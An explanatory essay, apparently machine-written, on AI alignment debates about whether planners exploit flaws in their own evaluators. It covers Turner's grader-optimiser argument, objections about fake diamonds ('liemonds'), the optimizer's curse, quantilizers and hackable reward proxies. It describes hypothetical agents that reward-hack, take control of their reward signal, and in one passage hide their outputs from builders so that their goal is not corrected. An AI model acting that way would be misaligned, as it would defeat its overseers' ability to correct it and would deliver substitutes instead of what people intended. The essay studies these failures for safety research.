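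Turner then pointed to a second difference, which is that the two programs would think of different plans. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman judge plans differently, but they also come up with different plans, because they have spent years caring about different things. A program rewarded in training for high grades would have learned tricks for getting them and might suggest studying the grader's code. A program rewarded for diamonds would have had no reason to learn such tricks.

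Shah accepted this but said it changed the argument. Turner had been comparing what the two agents want, and now the difference depended on what training had rewarded, which his comparison had left out. Turner admitted he was still somewhat confused about exactly where to draw the line, which was why he had relied on examples. Shah could find no definition of a grader-optimiser that excluded Turner's code but included the methods Turner wanted people to abandon.

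Shah seems right about the code. If the generator never produces plans that fool the evaluator, it protects an unreflective planner just as well as a reflective one. Reflection matters when the generator is creative enough to produce such plans, or when the planner can choose to search far beyond what it learned in training.

### What the evaluator could be wrong about

A planner can distrust a high score only if there is something the score could be wrong about. In the first case above, the score was wrong about the amount of diamond. People also distrust their own judgement about what is good, but it is harder to say what they are comparing that judgement with.

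Vivek Hebbar suggested an answer in the online discussion of Turner's argument. On his account, the agent tries to maximize an idealized utility function, $U$, that it cannot calculate, and its evaluator, $E$, roughly approximates $U$. One candidate for $U$ is a person's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

Let $p^*$ be the plan "use $E$ to score a huge number of plans, then carry out the highest-scoring one". The agent knows roughly how $E$ works, so it expects some plans to have high $E$ but low $U$. In a large enough search, one of these plans is likely to have the highest score. The agent therefore expects $U(p^*)$ to be low. Since $E$ is its best estimate of $U$, $E(p^*)$ is low too, and the agent doesn't carry out the search.

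The agent can give $p^*$ a low score without contradiction, even though the winning plan, by definition, has the highest score of all those considered. When the agent scores $p^*$, it doesn't yet know which plan will win, so it judges the search by what such searches tend to produce.

Hebbar's account also explains why an agent would want to improve its evaluator. The agent would replace $E$ with another evaluator that it believed was closer to $U$. It resembles those agents in Everitt and colleagues' later work that treat the intended reward function as an unknown fact.

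Turner doubted that people work this way, though he wasn't sure Hebbar had meant to say they do. In his view, a person has a collection of crude habits and no separate, sophisticated utility function that the habits approximate. He thought the habits themselves steer the person's thinking, including thoughts about how to judge things better, so he saw no need for a further source of caring.

Another participant in the discussion found Hebbar's idea tempting but didn't know what his own idealized utility function was. He had first read about coherent extrapolated volition in a blog post, and asked what he could have been approximating before that. He might change his mind about coherent extrapolated volition if it turned out to be a bad idea. Yet he believed that plans could fool him, because he had done things he later regretted and had seen other people fall for propaganda and bad ideas.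 He tried to improve his judgement by looking for patterns in these mistakes, thinking about ethical dilemmas and talking to others.

Another suggestion was to compare two evaluations an agent actually makes, one before it acts and one afterwards. For instance, someone might expect to like coffee and find it disgusting, or discover that an investment was much riskier than it looked. In each case the earlier judgement was wrong by the standard of the later one, and saying so doesn't require an idealized utility function.

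This works well for coffee, but it fails if a plan changes the later evaluation, for example by rewriting the evaluator. So the planner has to decide which later judgements to trust, and it can use only its current values and beliefs to do so.

Turner's argument probably doesn't need an idealized utility function in the simplest cases. Suppose the planner values diamonds, and its world model predicts that a month of imagining persuasive machines will leave the workshop empty. The planner can see that a high score for that month would be false without appealing to a higher standard. Hebbar's account is more useful when the world model contains all the facts and the planner is still unsure what to value. Shah gives the example of a cheaper process that adds impurities to each stone. The planner may know exactly how many impurities there are and still be unsure whether the result counts as diamond.

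### Graders that are simple and never change

Steven Byrnes, another AI alignment researcher, thought Turner was really objecting to graders that are simple, never updated, and required to judge an enormous range of plans, including very strange ones. These graders also score plans only by their outcomes, so they can't penalize a plan for seeming "sketchy".

A more complicated grader would have some of the virtues that Turner attributes to values. For example, it might compare each plan with a billion stored patterns and take a weighted average of their grades. Deleting a few patterns would make little difference, just as a person can lose a few habits and still value candy. A grader that kept learning could also become harder to fool as the plans became more unusual. An evaluator like the one in *My AGI Threat Model*, which can score steps such as "keep searching for another hour", could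 give low marks to dangerous lines of thought.

Turner replied that having a grader doesn't make an agent a grader-optimiser. Suppose he thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and chooses the one that sounds the most fun. He has used an evaluator to compare plans, but his goal is to have fun. He would be a grader-optimiser if his only goal were to find the plan he would rate as the most fun. He would then accept a plan that tricked him into rating it highly, even if it turned out to be dull. After the two talked further, Turner attributed most of their apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing.

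Byrnes therefore does not dispute the three premises as they apply to the planner's own standard. He denies that an agent must do without a grader to benefit from them. He also thinks the prediction in the third premise has a limited effect, because the planner decides for itself which plans count as fooling it. A plan that horrifies its programmers may strike it as a clever way to make diamonds. Turner's argument does not protect against such a plan, because the planner isn't deceiving itself.

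A later comment distinguishes the two kinds of agent more sharply. People do what they feel motivated to do, almost by definition, but they don't spend their time working out how to feel as motivated as possible. Someone who did would be a kind of hedonist. Similarly, every planner with an evaluator tends to choose plans that the evaluator scores highly, but only some planners represent the evaluator in their world model and make its output their goal. The comment adds that powerful reinforcement learning could turn a planner that doesn't do this into one that does, though not inevitably. Turner said he found nothing in this to disagree with.

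### Whether self-knowledge is enough

Shah raised a different objection to the contrast between the two children. Turner had written that an agent that values diamonds wants to avoid errors in its evaluator, while a grader-optimiser looks for them. Shah thought the important difference was whether an agent can reflect on its evaluator.

He first considered agents without this ability. If nothing in the agent can question its evaluator, the agent has no standard by which the evaluator could be wrong. An agent that simply maximizes an external reward signal would be pursuing something its designers didn't intend, but it wouldn't do better by its own standards if it stopped.

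Shah argued that an agent that can reflect on its evaluator will want to avoid errors, and that this should be as true of a grader-optimiser as of an agent that values diamonds. When the agent that values diamonds considers the process that adds impurities, even a tiny gain in efficiency could matter enormously across a large fleet of factories, so the agent has a strong incentive to accept the change. To avoid a mistake, it must spend time making its concept of diamond more precise. Shah thought one could describe this as a search for weaknesses in the concept, with the agent trying to defend against that search.

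Turner described a man named Bill who wants only to believe he has diamonds, and studies neuroscience to find better ways to delude himself. Turner considered Bill a clear case of a grader-optimiser. Shah thought Bill's goal was coherent and that Bill could still want to avoid errors in pursuing it. For example, Bill might worry that if he put electrodes in his brain, the person who felt pleased about the diamonds would no longer really be him, so he might study consciousness before going ahead.

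Charles Foster, who defended Turner's position, conceded that if an agent can't question its evaluator, the evaluator can't be mistaken by the agent's own standards. For other agents, he divided the evaluator into a part that predicts a plan's outcome and a part that scores that outcome. An agent that wants its real outcomes to score well will use its self-knowledge to find and correct bad predictions. A grader-optimiser wants the highest score for the plan itself, so a bad prediction that raises this score is as good as a true one. It would study how the predictor works in order to exploit it.

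In the diamond workshop, before deciding, an agent that cares about the outcome would want to find out that the new catalyst fouls the press. A grader-optimiser of Foster's kind would prefer not to know, because the discovery would cut the plan's score from 600 to 150. Both agents could have the same knowledge of how their evaluators go wrong.

Shah replied that if Foster defined grader-optimisers so narrowly that they couldn't care about their graders' errors, then grader-optimisers fell under Shah's first case. They would have no internal conflict, because they would want only high scores. He added that a grader could give high scores to plans that made it harder to fool. Foster answered that at least one of these plans would have to score higher than every plan that tricked the grader, since otherwise the agent would choose a trick. Shah agreed, but didn't think this settled which design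 was better. He pointed out that value-child's mother also has to give her child the right values.

Shah's objection weakens the third premise as an argument for a special kind of agent. Predicting that a search will end in self-deception takes self-knowledge, which a grader-optimiser can also have. But Foster shows that this prediction discourages the search only if the agent wants something that self-deception would fail to produce. Bill can be careful about electrodes because he wants to remain himself as well as get a high score. He has no similar goal that would make him worry about whether the diamonds are real.

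### Turning values into targets

One critic also challenged Turner's first premise, that values steer thinking. He agreed that it describes most people most of the time, but said it doesn't describe people at their most effective. He imagined value-child moving to a tropical island during a pandemic and taking his lessons online. His grandmother bakes him cakes, the sea is just outside and nobody makes him watch his lectures. The habits that kept him working at school depended on teachers, timetables and friends, so few of them apply on the island.

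The boy might spend weeks learning new habits, or he might work out what his old habits were for, make "working hard" an explicit goal, and plan how to achieve it on the island. The critic expects capable, reflective agents to do the same with all their values, working out what their habits are for and then pursuing those aims directly. An agent that does this might get its own values wrong. For example, a kind person might reduce many separate habits of kindness to a single moral theory and then follow it to extremes.

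If this is right, reflection can help the planner avoid fooling itself, but it can also create a target for the planner to optimize. The planner would still have a reason not to deceive itself about the new goal, so the rest of Turner's argument could still hold. But the planner would have lost the tolerance for small flaws that came from many overlapping habits. Turner accepts that small changes to an agent's values could sometimes cause large changes in its behaviour, and calls this a key source of danger.

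Turner also imagined Nate Soares, another researcher in the field, objecting that as an AI improves itself, it can consider more options, which would bring back the optimizer's curse in full. Turner answered that an AI that cares about diamonds wouldn't want to become "smart" in a way that made it delude itself, because it would predict that this leads to fewer diamonds. The imagined Soares replied that the AI would then have to solve the alignment problem for its own successors. Turner agreed that it would face a problem of this kind, but expected it to have advantages that human designers lack.

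That answer relies on the AI correctly predicting how each improvement will affect its judgement. Shah doubted that an AI with good values would automatically be able to do this. He thought that if people could edit their own brains, several would destroy themselves through carelessness, however much they wanted to avoid it.

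## The objection that the planner's own values may endorse the substitute

Turner's argument is about plans that fool the planner. In a later online discussion of whether a powerful AI's safety must hold up against an adversary, one participant accepted that a reflective planner might avoid such plans. But they said a harder problem remained, because a planner can also go wrong by pursuing something that its own values count as a success. Another participant defended Turner's view.

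The person who started the discussion understood why ChatGPT needed protection from users who were trying to break it, but couldn't see who would attack a powerful system from the inside. The objector answered that the attack would come from the planner's own search for high scores. Someone else compared this to a tabletop game in which the players discover that the rules let them make an enormous bomb from bread, garlic and a healing potion. The players ruin the game master's carefully planned battles just by playing well, even though they aren't his enemies.

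### Diamonds and liemonds

The objector imagined "liemonds", fakes that are much easier to make than diamonds and that the agent's evaluator counts as diamonds. The agent's real goal is then diamonds plus liemonds. In the diamond workshop, moissanite is a liemond, and the planner can make 5,000 grams of it in the time it takes to make 400 grams of diamond.

The objector then lets the agent choose between simulating other superintelligences, researching diamonds and researching liemonds. The agent is reflective, so it rules out the first for the reason Turner gave. It chooses to research liemonds because it sees that it could make far more of them than diamonds. The people watching still don't get their diamonds, even though the agent's self-knowledge protected it from deception.

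The objector made the same distinction with money. An agent that wants a million dollars would reject a plan to make itself believe it had the money, for the same reason that Turner's diamond program rejects rewriting its evaluator. But the agent could also print a million dollars in counterfeit notes. If its training had left it valuing fake notes as highly as real ones, it would be satisfied with the result.

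### What training would lead the planner to look for

The defender drew on Turner's essay *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, which develops his claim that values steer an agent's thinking. The defender described planning as a general tool that an agent uses when it wants to. A person might use it to find a route to a bar or work out how to get promoted. An agent could also use it to look for ways to get the highest possible score from its evaluator, and might get some very strange plans. But the defender saw no reason why an agent would do this by default.

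On the defender's account, rewards for getting diamonds strengthen the habits of thought that led to them, such as checking whether something looks like a diamond. The agent never meets a liemond, so it doesn't develop habits that favour liemonds over diamonds. The defender recommended Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, which describes how fairly simple training methods might produce an AI that makes lots of diamonds. The only test in Turner's story is whether the AI ends up caring about diamonds, even if it doesn't maximize them or it kills everyone. Turner told one reader that he imagined people watching 50 to 1,000 times whether the agent approached an object.

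The defender added that people make diamonds and liemonds in different ways, so an agent that tries and fails to make diamonds may produce junk but won't produce liemonds by accident. If it needs to know more, it can run experiments, read about diamonds or ask people, and most of what it learns will be about real diamonds. The defender accepted that an agent that knew nothing about liemonds would take one it came across, but denied that it would go looking for them.

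The defender also expected this to reinforce itself. As the agent found more diamonds, it would get better at finding them, and diamonds would make up more of what it found. But the defender acknowledged that this could work the other way, since an agent that accepted many liemonds early on would get better at finding liemonds.

Mistakes in training could have a similar effect. In a separate discussion of Turner's diamond story, one reader worried that the trainers might accidentally include some cubic zirconia (another diamond substitute) or show the agent an unrepresentative selection of diamonds. The reply was that trainers would need to be careful about the objects the agent saw, which is far easier than grading every imaginable plan correctly. That is a fair point about the trainers' workload, but even a small mistake might be enough to make the agent value a substitute.

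### New environments and the uploading comparison

The objector thought the defender was relying on "patches". If the evaluator can't tell liemonds from diamonds, something in the search must steer the agent away from liemonds. But the search might learn to avoid only the type of liemond that was possible during training. If a second type became possible after the agent's release, a good planner would soon think of making it. The objector compared this to looking for needles in a haystack. Patches might reduce the needles from 1,000 to 5, but the agent would still be very good at finding them.

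The objector also doubted that training would produce these patches. Suppose the agent finds a new flaw in its evaluator every 100 training steps, and the trainers' feedback takes 50 steps to correct it. During those 50 steps, the agent's habit of trying strange tricks is reinforced. The feedback then corrects the evaluator but doesn't penalize the habit, which may survive until the agent finds the next flaw. The defender replied that habits of making diamonds would be reinforced the whole time, so the habit of trying tricks would have less and less influence. The objector considered penalizing the search for tricks as well, but thought this would discourage exploration.

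The defender didn't think that a search needed special patches to avoid liemonds, because there are so many possible plans that any competent agent has to ignore most of them, and this agent is looking for diamonds. The objector replied that an agent at least as intelligent as a human would think of liemonds anyway, just as Nikola Tesla invented a three-phase motor without ever having seen one. An agent that can plan to open a printing shop can probably also plan to print counterfeit money. The defender agreed that the agent could think of such a plan, but didn't expect it to want to carry the plan out.

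To show why a planner's own values might endorse the substitute, the objector described a person who cares about saving lives. This person imagines uploading people's minds into a pleasant computer simulation where they can do things together, and decides that the uploaded people would count as alive. They conclude that they can save many lives by helping people freeze their heads for later uploading. Everyone this person had saved before had a body and genes. Evolution shaped people to pass on their genes, so the plan is a strange hack by that standard, but the person sees it as a new way of doing what they always wanted.

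The comparison weakens the defender's claim that the agent has no reason to look for liemonds. The person thought of uploading while looking for ways to save lives, not for a loophole in their own values. A planner looking for more efficient ways to make diamonds could come across liemonds in the same way.

But the comparison also helps the defender. The person has to decide whether an uploaded mind would really be alive. If they later concluded that it would only be a copy, they would give up the plan because of their own values. Whether the planner could change its mind about liemonds in this way depends on what it thinks its diamond goal is about.

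### Whether the evaluator's output is the goal

The two eventually agreed that much of their disagreement was about whether the agent aims for a high score from its evaluator. The defender appealed to Turner's 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", in which Turner argues that reward is mainly a signal that changes an agent during training. When an agent receives a reward, the training algorithm strengthens the thoughts and habits that led to it. This doesn't necessarily make the agent want rewards. If the diamond planner was thinking about presses and graphite when it received its rewards, its training would strengthen those thoughts. It might later learn that a certain button delivers the reward and still have no desire to press it.

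Another participant gave a similar example from language models. Training put enormous pressure on GPT-3 to reduce its errors in predicting text. But if someone asked it to choose its own training material, it wouldn't choose the most predictable text.

However, an agent could still learn to want reward from experience. In another discussion, someone thought a person wouldn't want to press a button that directly stimulated their brain's reward system, but agreed that they would want to press it again once they had. An agent that happened to take control of its reward during training might change in the same way. Turner's argument also doesn't apply to agents that maximize reward by design, such as some of those in the proofs about delusion boxes.

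The objector accepted Turner's claim about reward but doubted that it extended to the evaluator. In the example, the agent received rewards for real diamonds, so an agent that wanted reward would either make diamonds or take control of the reward. But the evaluator is part of the agent and gives liemonds a high score, and the agent may use it in every decision. The defender replied, as Turner had replied to Byrnes, that using an evaluator doesn't make its output the goal.

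To make the disagreement concrete, the objector asked about an agent that uses Monte Carlo tree search. This agent tries out many sequences of actions in its world model, uses a value network to score where they lead, and takes the action with the highest expected score. The objector thought this agent was clearly optimizing for its value function. The defender accepted this description of the design, though the agent would also need some way to propose actions.

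The defender's concession matters because an agent can choose liemonds without wanting high scores. The tree-search agent would also refuse to rewrite its value network. But it chooses the predicted outcome that scores highest, so it will make liemonds if that outcome is a shed full of them.

The objector's next example was an agent that chooses between complete histories of what might happen, including its own action. It picks a history $h$ at random with probability

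$$P(h) = \frac{\exp(U(h)/T)}{\sum_{h'} \exp(U(h')/T)}$$

Here $U$ is the agent's utility function, and $T$ controls how strongly the agent prefers high utility. Suppose the agent values each gram of diamond or liemond at one point, and compares a history with 400 grams of diamond to one with 5,000 grams of liemonds. It is about 100 times as likely to choose the liemonds if $T$ is 1,000, and about 10,000 times as likely if $T$ is 500.

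The defender agreed that this agent would need a utility function that reliably scored every possible history, but didn't expect anyone to build a capable agent this way, because it would have too many histories to consider. The objector pointed out that, for some simple kinds of world model, a program can choose from this distribution without examining each history separately.

The defender thought a capable agent would more likely generate a limited number of plans that resembled its past successes and choose the best one. For example, suppose someone uses an image generator to produce 10,000 faces and keeps the 5 that a face detector rates highest. The defender was willing to bet that all 5 would still be faces, even if some meaningless patterns would have scored higher. The objector agreed that such a search could be safe if it stayed small enough.

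The defender and the objector also discussed agents that don't use an evaluator when they make decisions. In an actor-critic design, one network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, scores the results during training. The defender argued that the critic shapes the actor's habits, but the actor doesn't aim for high scores from the critic. The objector replied that the actor could still inherit the critic's mistakes. If the critic overrates blue diamonds, the actor will learn to value blueness, and if it later finds a bucket of blue paint, it might paint its diamonds blue.

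So the actor may still adopt a substitute, even if the defender is right that it doesn't aim for high scores. But the actor in this example saw blue diamonds during training, so the critic's mistake could influence it. If it had never seen counterfeit money, its training would have given it no comparable reason to prefer fake notes to real ones. The example shows that an actor can inherit a mistake that affected its training, but not that it will exploit every mistake the critic would make.

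*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) examines AI systems that help align a main system. It separately assesses whether the main system could exploit its helper and whether it would have an incentive to, and finds at least some risk of exploitation in every approach it considers. It treats flaws in the helpers as the greatest concern because they can affect the main system's alignment, whereas an aligned main system with exploitable flaws wouldn't necessarily be dangerous. The critic acts as a helper when it trains the actor. If the critic's mistakes have already become part of the actor's values, the actor can't be treated as an aligned system with a few harmless flaws.

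### When a substitute would be a mistake by the planner's own standard

The defender also explained what it could mean for an agent to be wrong about its own goal. The defender's idea of a diamond included hardness, an association with engagement rings, and probably some misconceptions, so a reputable jeweller could sell them a fake. But the defender treated this idea as a pointer to something real, and could correct it by learning more about the world. If a stone turned out to be glass, buying it would have been a mistake by the defender's own standard.

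A planner could treat its diamond goal the same way. Suppose it values whatever material the stones in its training were made of. It first thinks moissanite is the same material, but then learns that it isn't. It would stop making moissanite because, by its own standard, it had been making the wrong thing.

Another planner might value anything clear, hard and glittering. It could know the same chemistry and keep making moissanite. It could look up the word "diamond" and understand that its builders had wanted something else, without wanting that thing itself. It might hide the moissanite from its builders so that they don't change its goal, but then it would be deceiving them rather than itself.

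The builders can use the physical definition on Arbital to identify which of the two planners they want, but the definition doesn't give the planner a reason to care about it. People also disagree about substitutes even when they know all the facts. Some buyers are happy with a lab-grown diamond and others want a mined one, though both may know exactly how each stone was formed.

A planner would need some way to question its evaluator's judgement. People may be able to do this partly because they have more than one source of judgement. A reader of Steven Byrnes's work on how people see themselves suggested that a thoughtful person's considered view of what to do can be more coherent than their immediate sense of what is valuable, because it takes better account of abstract arguments. A planner that relied on a single fixed evaluator for everything would have no other judgement to compare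 with that evaluator's.

A pointer can also pick out the wrong thing. If the trainers accidentally included cubic zirconia among the diamonds, "whatever the training stones were" would be ambiguous. If the planner instead values whatever its builders would call a diamond, it might try to persuade them to call moissanite "diamond". It would then be in the same position as Turner's evaluation-child.

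Even when the pointer is right, doubt alone may not stop the planner from making the substitute. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that moissanite is what it really values. On the figures above, making 5,000 grams of moissanite has an expected value of $0.1 \times 5{,}000 = 500$, more than the 400 it would get from making diamonds. It would therefore make moissanite even though it thought this was probably a mistake.

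The planner would do better to find out first whether moissanite counts. If it could learn this for certain, it would make moissanite if the answer was yes and diamonds if it was no, for an expected value of $0.1 \times 5{,}000 + 0.9 \times 400 = 860$. It would therefore be willing to give up as much as 360 grams' worth of production to get the answer. The planner that values anything clear, hard and glittering wouldn't give up any, because it would make moissanite whatever the answer was.

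## How far to search when the evaluator is known to err

Both sides of the argument about liemonds accepted that a search for high scores could be safe if it stayed small enough. How small depends on how often the evaluator errs and how badly. A planner that knows this about its own evaluator can calculate whether to correct its scores, consider fewer plans or choose among them differently.

### Why the top-scored plan disappoints

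Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied what happens when people take estimates of value at face value and pick the highest. Suppose the diamond planner has $N$ plans that would all produce the same amount of diamond. Its evaluator adds a random error to each score, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is right on average, but the plan with the highest score probably has an upward error. The planner should expect to overestimate it by

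$$M_N = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_N)\right]$$

where each $Z$ is a separate draw from that distribution. With one plan, $M_N$ is 0. It is 0.56 with two plans and 1.74 with fifteen, according to Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What causes post-decision disappointment?*. After that it grows slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) restates a classical result that it never exceeds $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, which is about 5.3 for a million plans.

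The overestimate shrinks when some plans are better than others, because the planner then often chooses the best plan for its true value rather than for an error in its estimate. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), Smith and Winkler give figures for three options. If all three have the same value, the expected overestimate is 0.85. If their values are one standard deviation apart, it falls to 0.54, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, it falls to 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation, so the overestimate shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported.

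Vilkkumaa and Liesiö looked for the effect in 5,610 highway contracts that California's transport department awarded between 2000 and 2014. The department usually chose the lowest bidder, and the projects cost $2.77 billion more in total than the winning bids. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö attributed about 67 per cent of the overrun (range 49 to 82 per cent) to selection and 24 per cent (range 0 to 45 per cent) to a general tendency to bid too low.

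None of this means the department should have ignored the bids. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who had worked on the same problem independently, points out that the curse makes the forecast too optimistic but doesn't make the decision wrong. A commenter on the online essay *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* similarly argued that if some choices are better than others, people who optimize will be disappointed but will still do better on average than people who don't.

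### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the decision-maker believed about such options before seeing the estimate. Suppose the planner knows that its plans produce 300 grams of diamond on average, with a standard deviation of 100, and that its evaluator's errors also have a standard deviation of 100. If $\mu$ is the prior average, $\sigma$ the spread of true values and $\tau$ the spread of the errors, the corrected value of a plan with score $v$ is

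$$\hat{v} = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}(v - \mu)$$

The fraction is one half here, so the planner moves every score halfway back to 300. The best of ten plans will score about 518 grams on average. The correction reduces this to 409, which is also what such a plan really produces on average. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö prove more generally that if the prior and the distribution of errors are right, a decision-maker who picks the highest corrected value should expect no disappointment.

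But the correction moves every score towards 300 by the same proportion, so the top plan stays on top. For a planner of this kind, Turner's critic was right that knowing about the curse doesn't change the choice.

The correction does matter if the planner has an alternative whose value it knows. If it could sell its graphite and buy 450 grams of diamond, it would use the press if it relied on the raw score of 518, but sell if it relied on the corrected score of 409.

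Correcting the scores can also change the planner's decision when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose the evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 20 grams for the familiar press and 200 for the new catalyst. The press scores 400 and the catalyst 600. The correction lowers the press to 396 and the catalyst to 360, so the planner runs the press as usual. Self-knowledge changes the decision in this case, but the planner had to know how large its errors were for each type of plan.

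### When the correction is wrong too

Arbital's entry *Goodhart's Curse* objects that the remedy assumes a perfect prior and perfect estimates of how large the errors are, and a wide search will also find the flaws in these. If the planner wrongly believed that its errors about the catalyst had a standard deviation of 50 grams, it would reduce the score of 600 only to 540 and choose the catalyst. When the planner considers thousands of types of plan, the ones whose scores it trusts too much will tend to rank highest.

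The entry illustrates how strongly selection favours unreliable scores. Five actions are each worth 10, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. Five others are each worth −20, and their errors have a standard deviation of 100. The highest estimate will belong to one of the bad actions about 90 per cent of the time. Statisticians also work on this problem. Mudd and colleagues (2025) designed a correction for companies that run many online experiments, and one of their aims was to make it less sensitive to the choice of prior.

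Turner answered worries about the curse by arguing that a small error differs from the largest possible one. The mathematics supports him for errors like those in the first example, where increasing the search from 10,000 plans to a million raises the expected overestimate only from about 3.9 to 4.9. *Goodhart's Curse* concedes that in a simple case of this kind, where scores and true values follow a joint normal distribution and rise together, picking the highest score is still the best strategy and will probably give a very good result.

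So the disagreement is about how large the evaluator's worst errors get as the search widens. If the errors are normally distributed, the largest one grows slowly. But an evaluator could be accurate on almost every plan and disastrously wrong about a few, as in Turner's story of the persuasive machine.

### A worked example with rare holes

The following example is invented, and its figures come from direct calculation. The true worth of an ordinary plan is a draw from a standard normal distribution, and the evaluator scores ordinary plans perfectly. One plan in 10,000 is a hole, which scores above every ordinary plan but is really worth −10. The planner considers $N$ plans and carries out the one with the highest score. If $p$ is the fraction of plans that are holes, the expected true value of its choice is

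$$(1-p)^N M_N - 10\left[1 - (1-p)^N\right]$$

The first term covers searches that contain no hole, and the second covers the rest.

| Plans considered | Chance of at least one hole | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −4.9 |

A wider search helps at first because it finds better ordinary plans, but the gains shrink while the chance of a hole keeps rising. The expected value peaks at about 2.5, when the planner considers roughly 250 plans. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) reports a simulation with a similar pattern, in which a rare, overrated class won 2 per cent of the time with one candidate and almost always with 8,192.

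A planner that cares about true value and knows how common and how costly the holes are will therefore stop after a few hundred plans. It doesn't need to know which plans are holes. If it believes the wrong rate, it will stop in the wrong place:

| Believed rate of holes | Plans it considers | Value it expects | Value it really gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 (correct) | 250 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
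| 1 in 1,000,000 | 17,000 | 3.7 | −7.5 |

Overestimating the rate of holes a hundredfold lowers the planner's expected value by about 1.3, while underestimating it by the same factor lowers it by about 10, so an uncertain planner has a reason to be cautious. Even if it were 90 per cent sure that the rate was one in a million, and gave a 10 per cent chance to one in 10,000, it would do better to consider 250 plans (expected value 2.8) than 17,000 (expected value 2.6).

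A grader-optimiser would never stop searching if searching used no time or other resources. Considering another plan can't lower the highest score it has found, and a plan that scores highly because of the evaluator's error is the kind it is searching for.

In the example, the safe limit also depends on how the planner generates plans. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a system which draws several candidates and keeps the best can find a rare exploit only if it proposes the exploit often enough for it to appear among the draws. If training had given the planner habits that made it propose holes a hundred times less often, it could safely consider 17,000 plans instead of 250. Turner's claim about the plans an agent would think of is relevant here, though such habits would raise the safe limit without removing it.

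The planner in this example can change only how much it searches. If holes in the evaluator had recognizable scores, such as a million points when no ordinary plan had ever scored above five, the planner could reject those plans and search without limit. Holes are harder to handle when their scores could also belong to exceptionally good plans.

### Choosing at random from the best plans

Another option is to consider many plans but not insist on the top one. Jessica Taylor proposed this in her 2016 paper on "quantilizers". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that is told to win money on the stock market and acts without regard to whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the ones people usually take. It ranks these by score and picks at random from the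 top fraction $q$, which is the top 10 per cent if $q$ is 0.1.

The random choice limits how much harm a hidden flaw can do. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the argument. If the base distribution $D$ picks an action $a$ with probability $D(a)$, the quantilizer picks it with probability at most

$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

With $q$ at 0.1, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If the base distribution's average hidden cost is at most $k$, the quantilizer's is at most $k/q$. Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee when only the average hidden cost under the base distribution is known.

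In the example with holes, a quantilizer with a very large supply of plans would get these results:

| Fraction it picks from | Chance of picking a hole | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.1% | 1.7 |
| Top 1% | 1% | 2.5 |
| Top 0.1% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Top 0.01% | 100% | −10 |

The top 1 per cent does about as well as the best of 250 plans, and widening the search doesn't make it worse. But the planner still has to choose $q$, and the right choice depends on how common the holes are. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) reaches a similar result for an agent that picks at random among situations whose observed reward, between 0 and 1, is above a threshold. One of its guarantees uses a threshold of 1 minus the square root of the fraction of situations with false rewards, which is 0.9 if one situation in 100 has a false reward and 0.99 if one in 10,000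 does.

The guarantee also covers only a single decision. A planner that accepts a 1 per cent chance of hitting a hole in each decision has a 63 per cent chance of hitting at least one over 100 independent decisions.

Carey points out that the guarantee also requires that the score not leave out large benefits. Suppose the score misses that half of the base plans leave the press cleaner, a gain of 50 grams, and the other half foul it, a loss of 50 grams. The average hidden cost is zero, so $k$ is zero, yet all the top-scored plans might foul the press. A weaker guarantee still holds if the hidden benefits have a known limit. If neither hidden benefits nor hidden costs have a limit, only copying the base distribution has a guarantee.

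A reflective planner might not want to remain a quantilizer. If it believed that its evaluator had no holes, it would expect better results from the top plan than from a random pick among the top 1 per cent, so it would have a reason to lower $q$ or replace the rule. The designers could impose the limit, but the planner would endorse it only if it believed that its highest scores were untrustworthy.

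### When some misranking is unavoidable

A planner might hope to escape these limits by improving its evaluator until it ranked every plan correctly. Joar Skalse and colleagues studied how far this is possible in the 2022 paper that defined a hackable proxy. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect under reward function $R$, with later rewards discounted. In symbols, $R$ and $R'$ are hackable if, for some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

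$$J_R(\pi) > J_R(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{R'}(\pi') > J_{R'}(\pi)$$

In the workshop, the press and the catalyst are such a pair, because the catalyst scores higher but has a lower true yield.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) applies the same definition to predictions. It keeps the reward function fixed and compares two models of how the world responds to actions, $T$ and $T'$. The models are exploitable if there are two policies for which

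$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

If $T$ is the real world and $T'$ is the planner's model of it, the planner will prefer the wrong policy of the two.

The main theorem covers both definitions. It applies to any set of policies that includes some policy and all slight variations of it. If two ways of valuing these policies differ at all in how they rank them, and neither gives every policy the same value, then they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. To see why, suppose the planner can adjust its policy slightly in any direction. If one adjustment raises the true value and lowers the predicted value, the policies before and after it are such a pair. If no adjustment anywhere does this, both values always rise and fall together, so they rank all the policies the same way.

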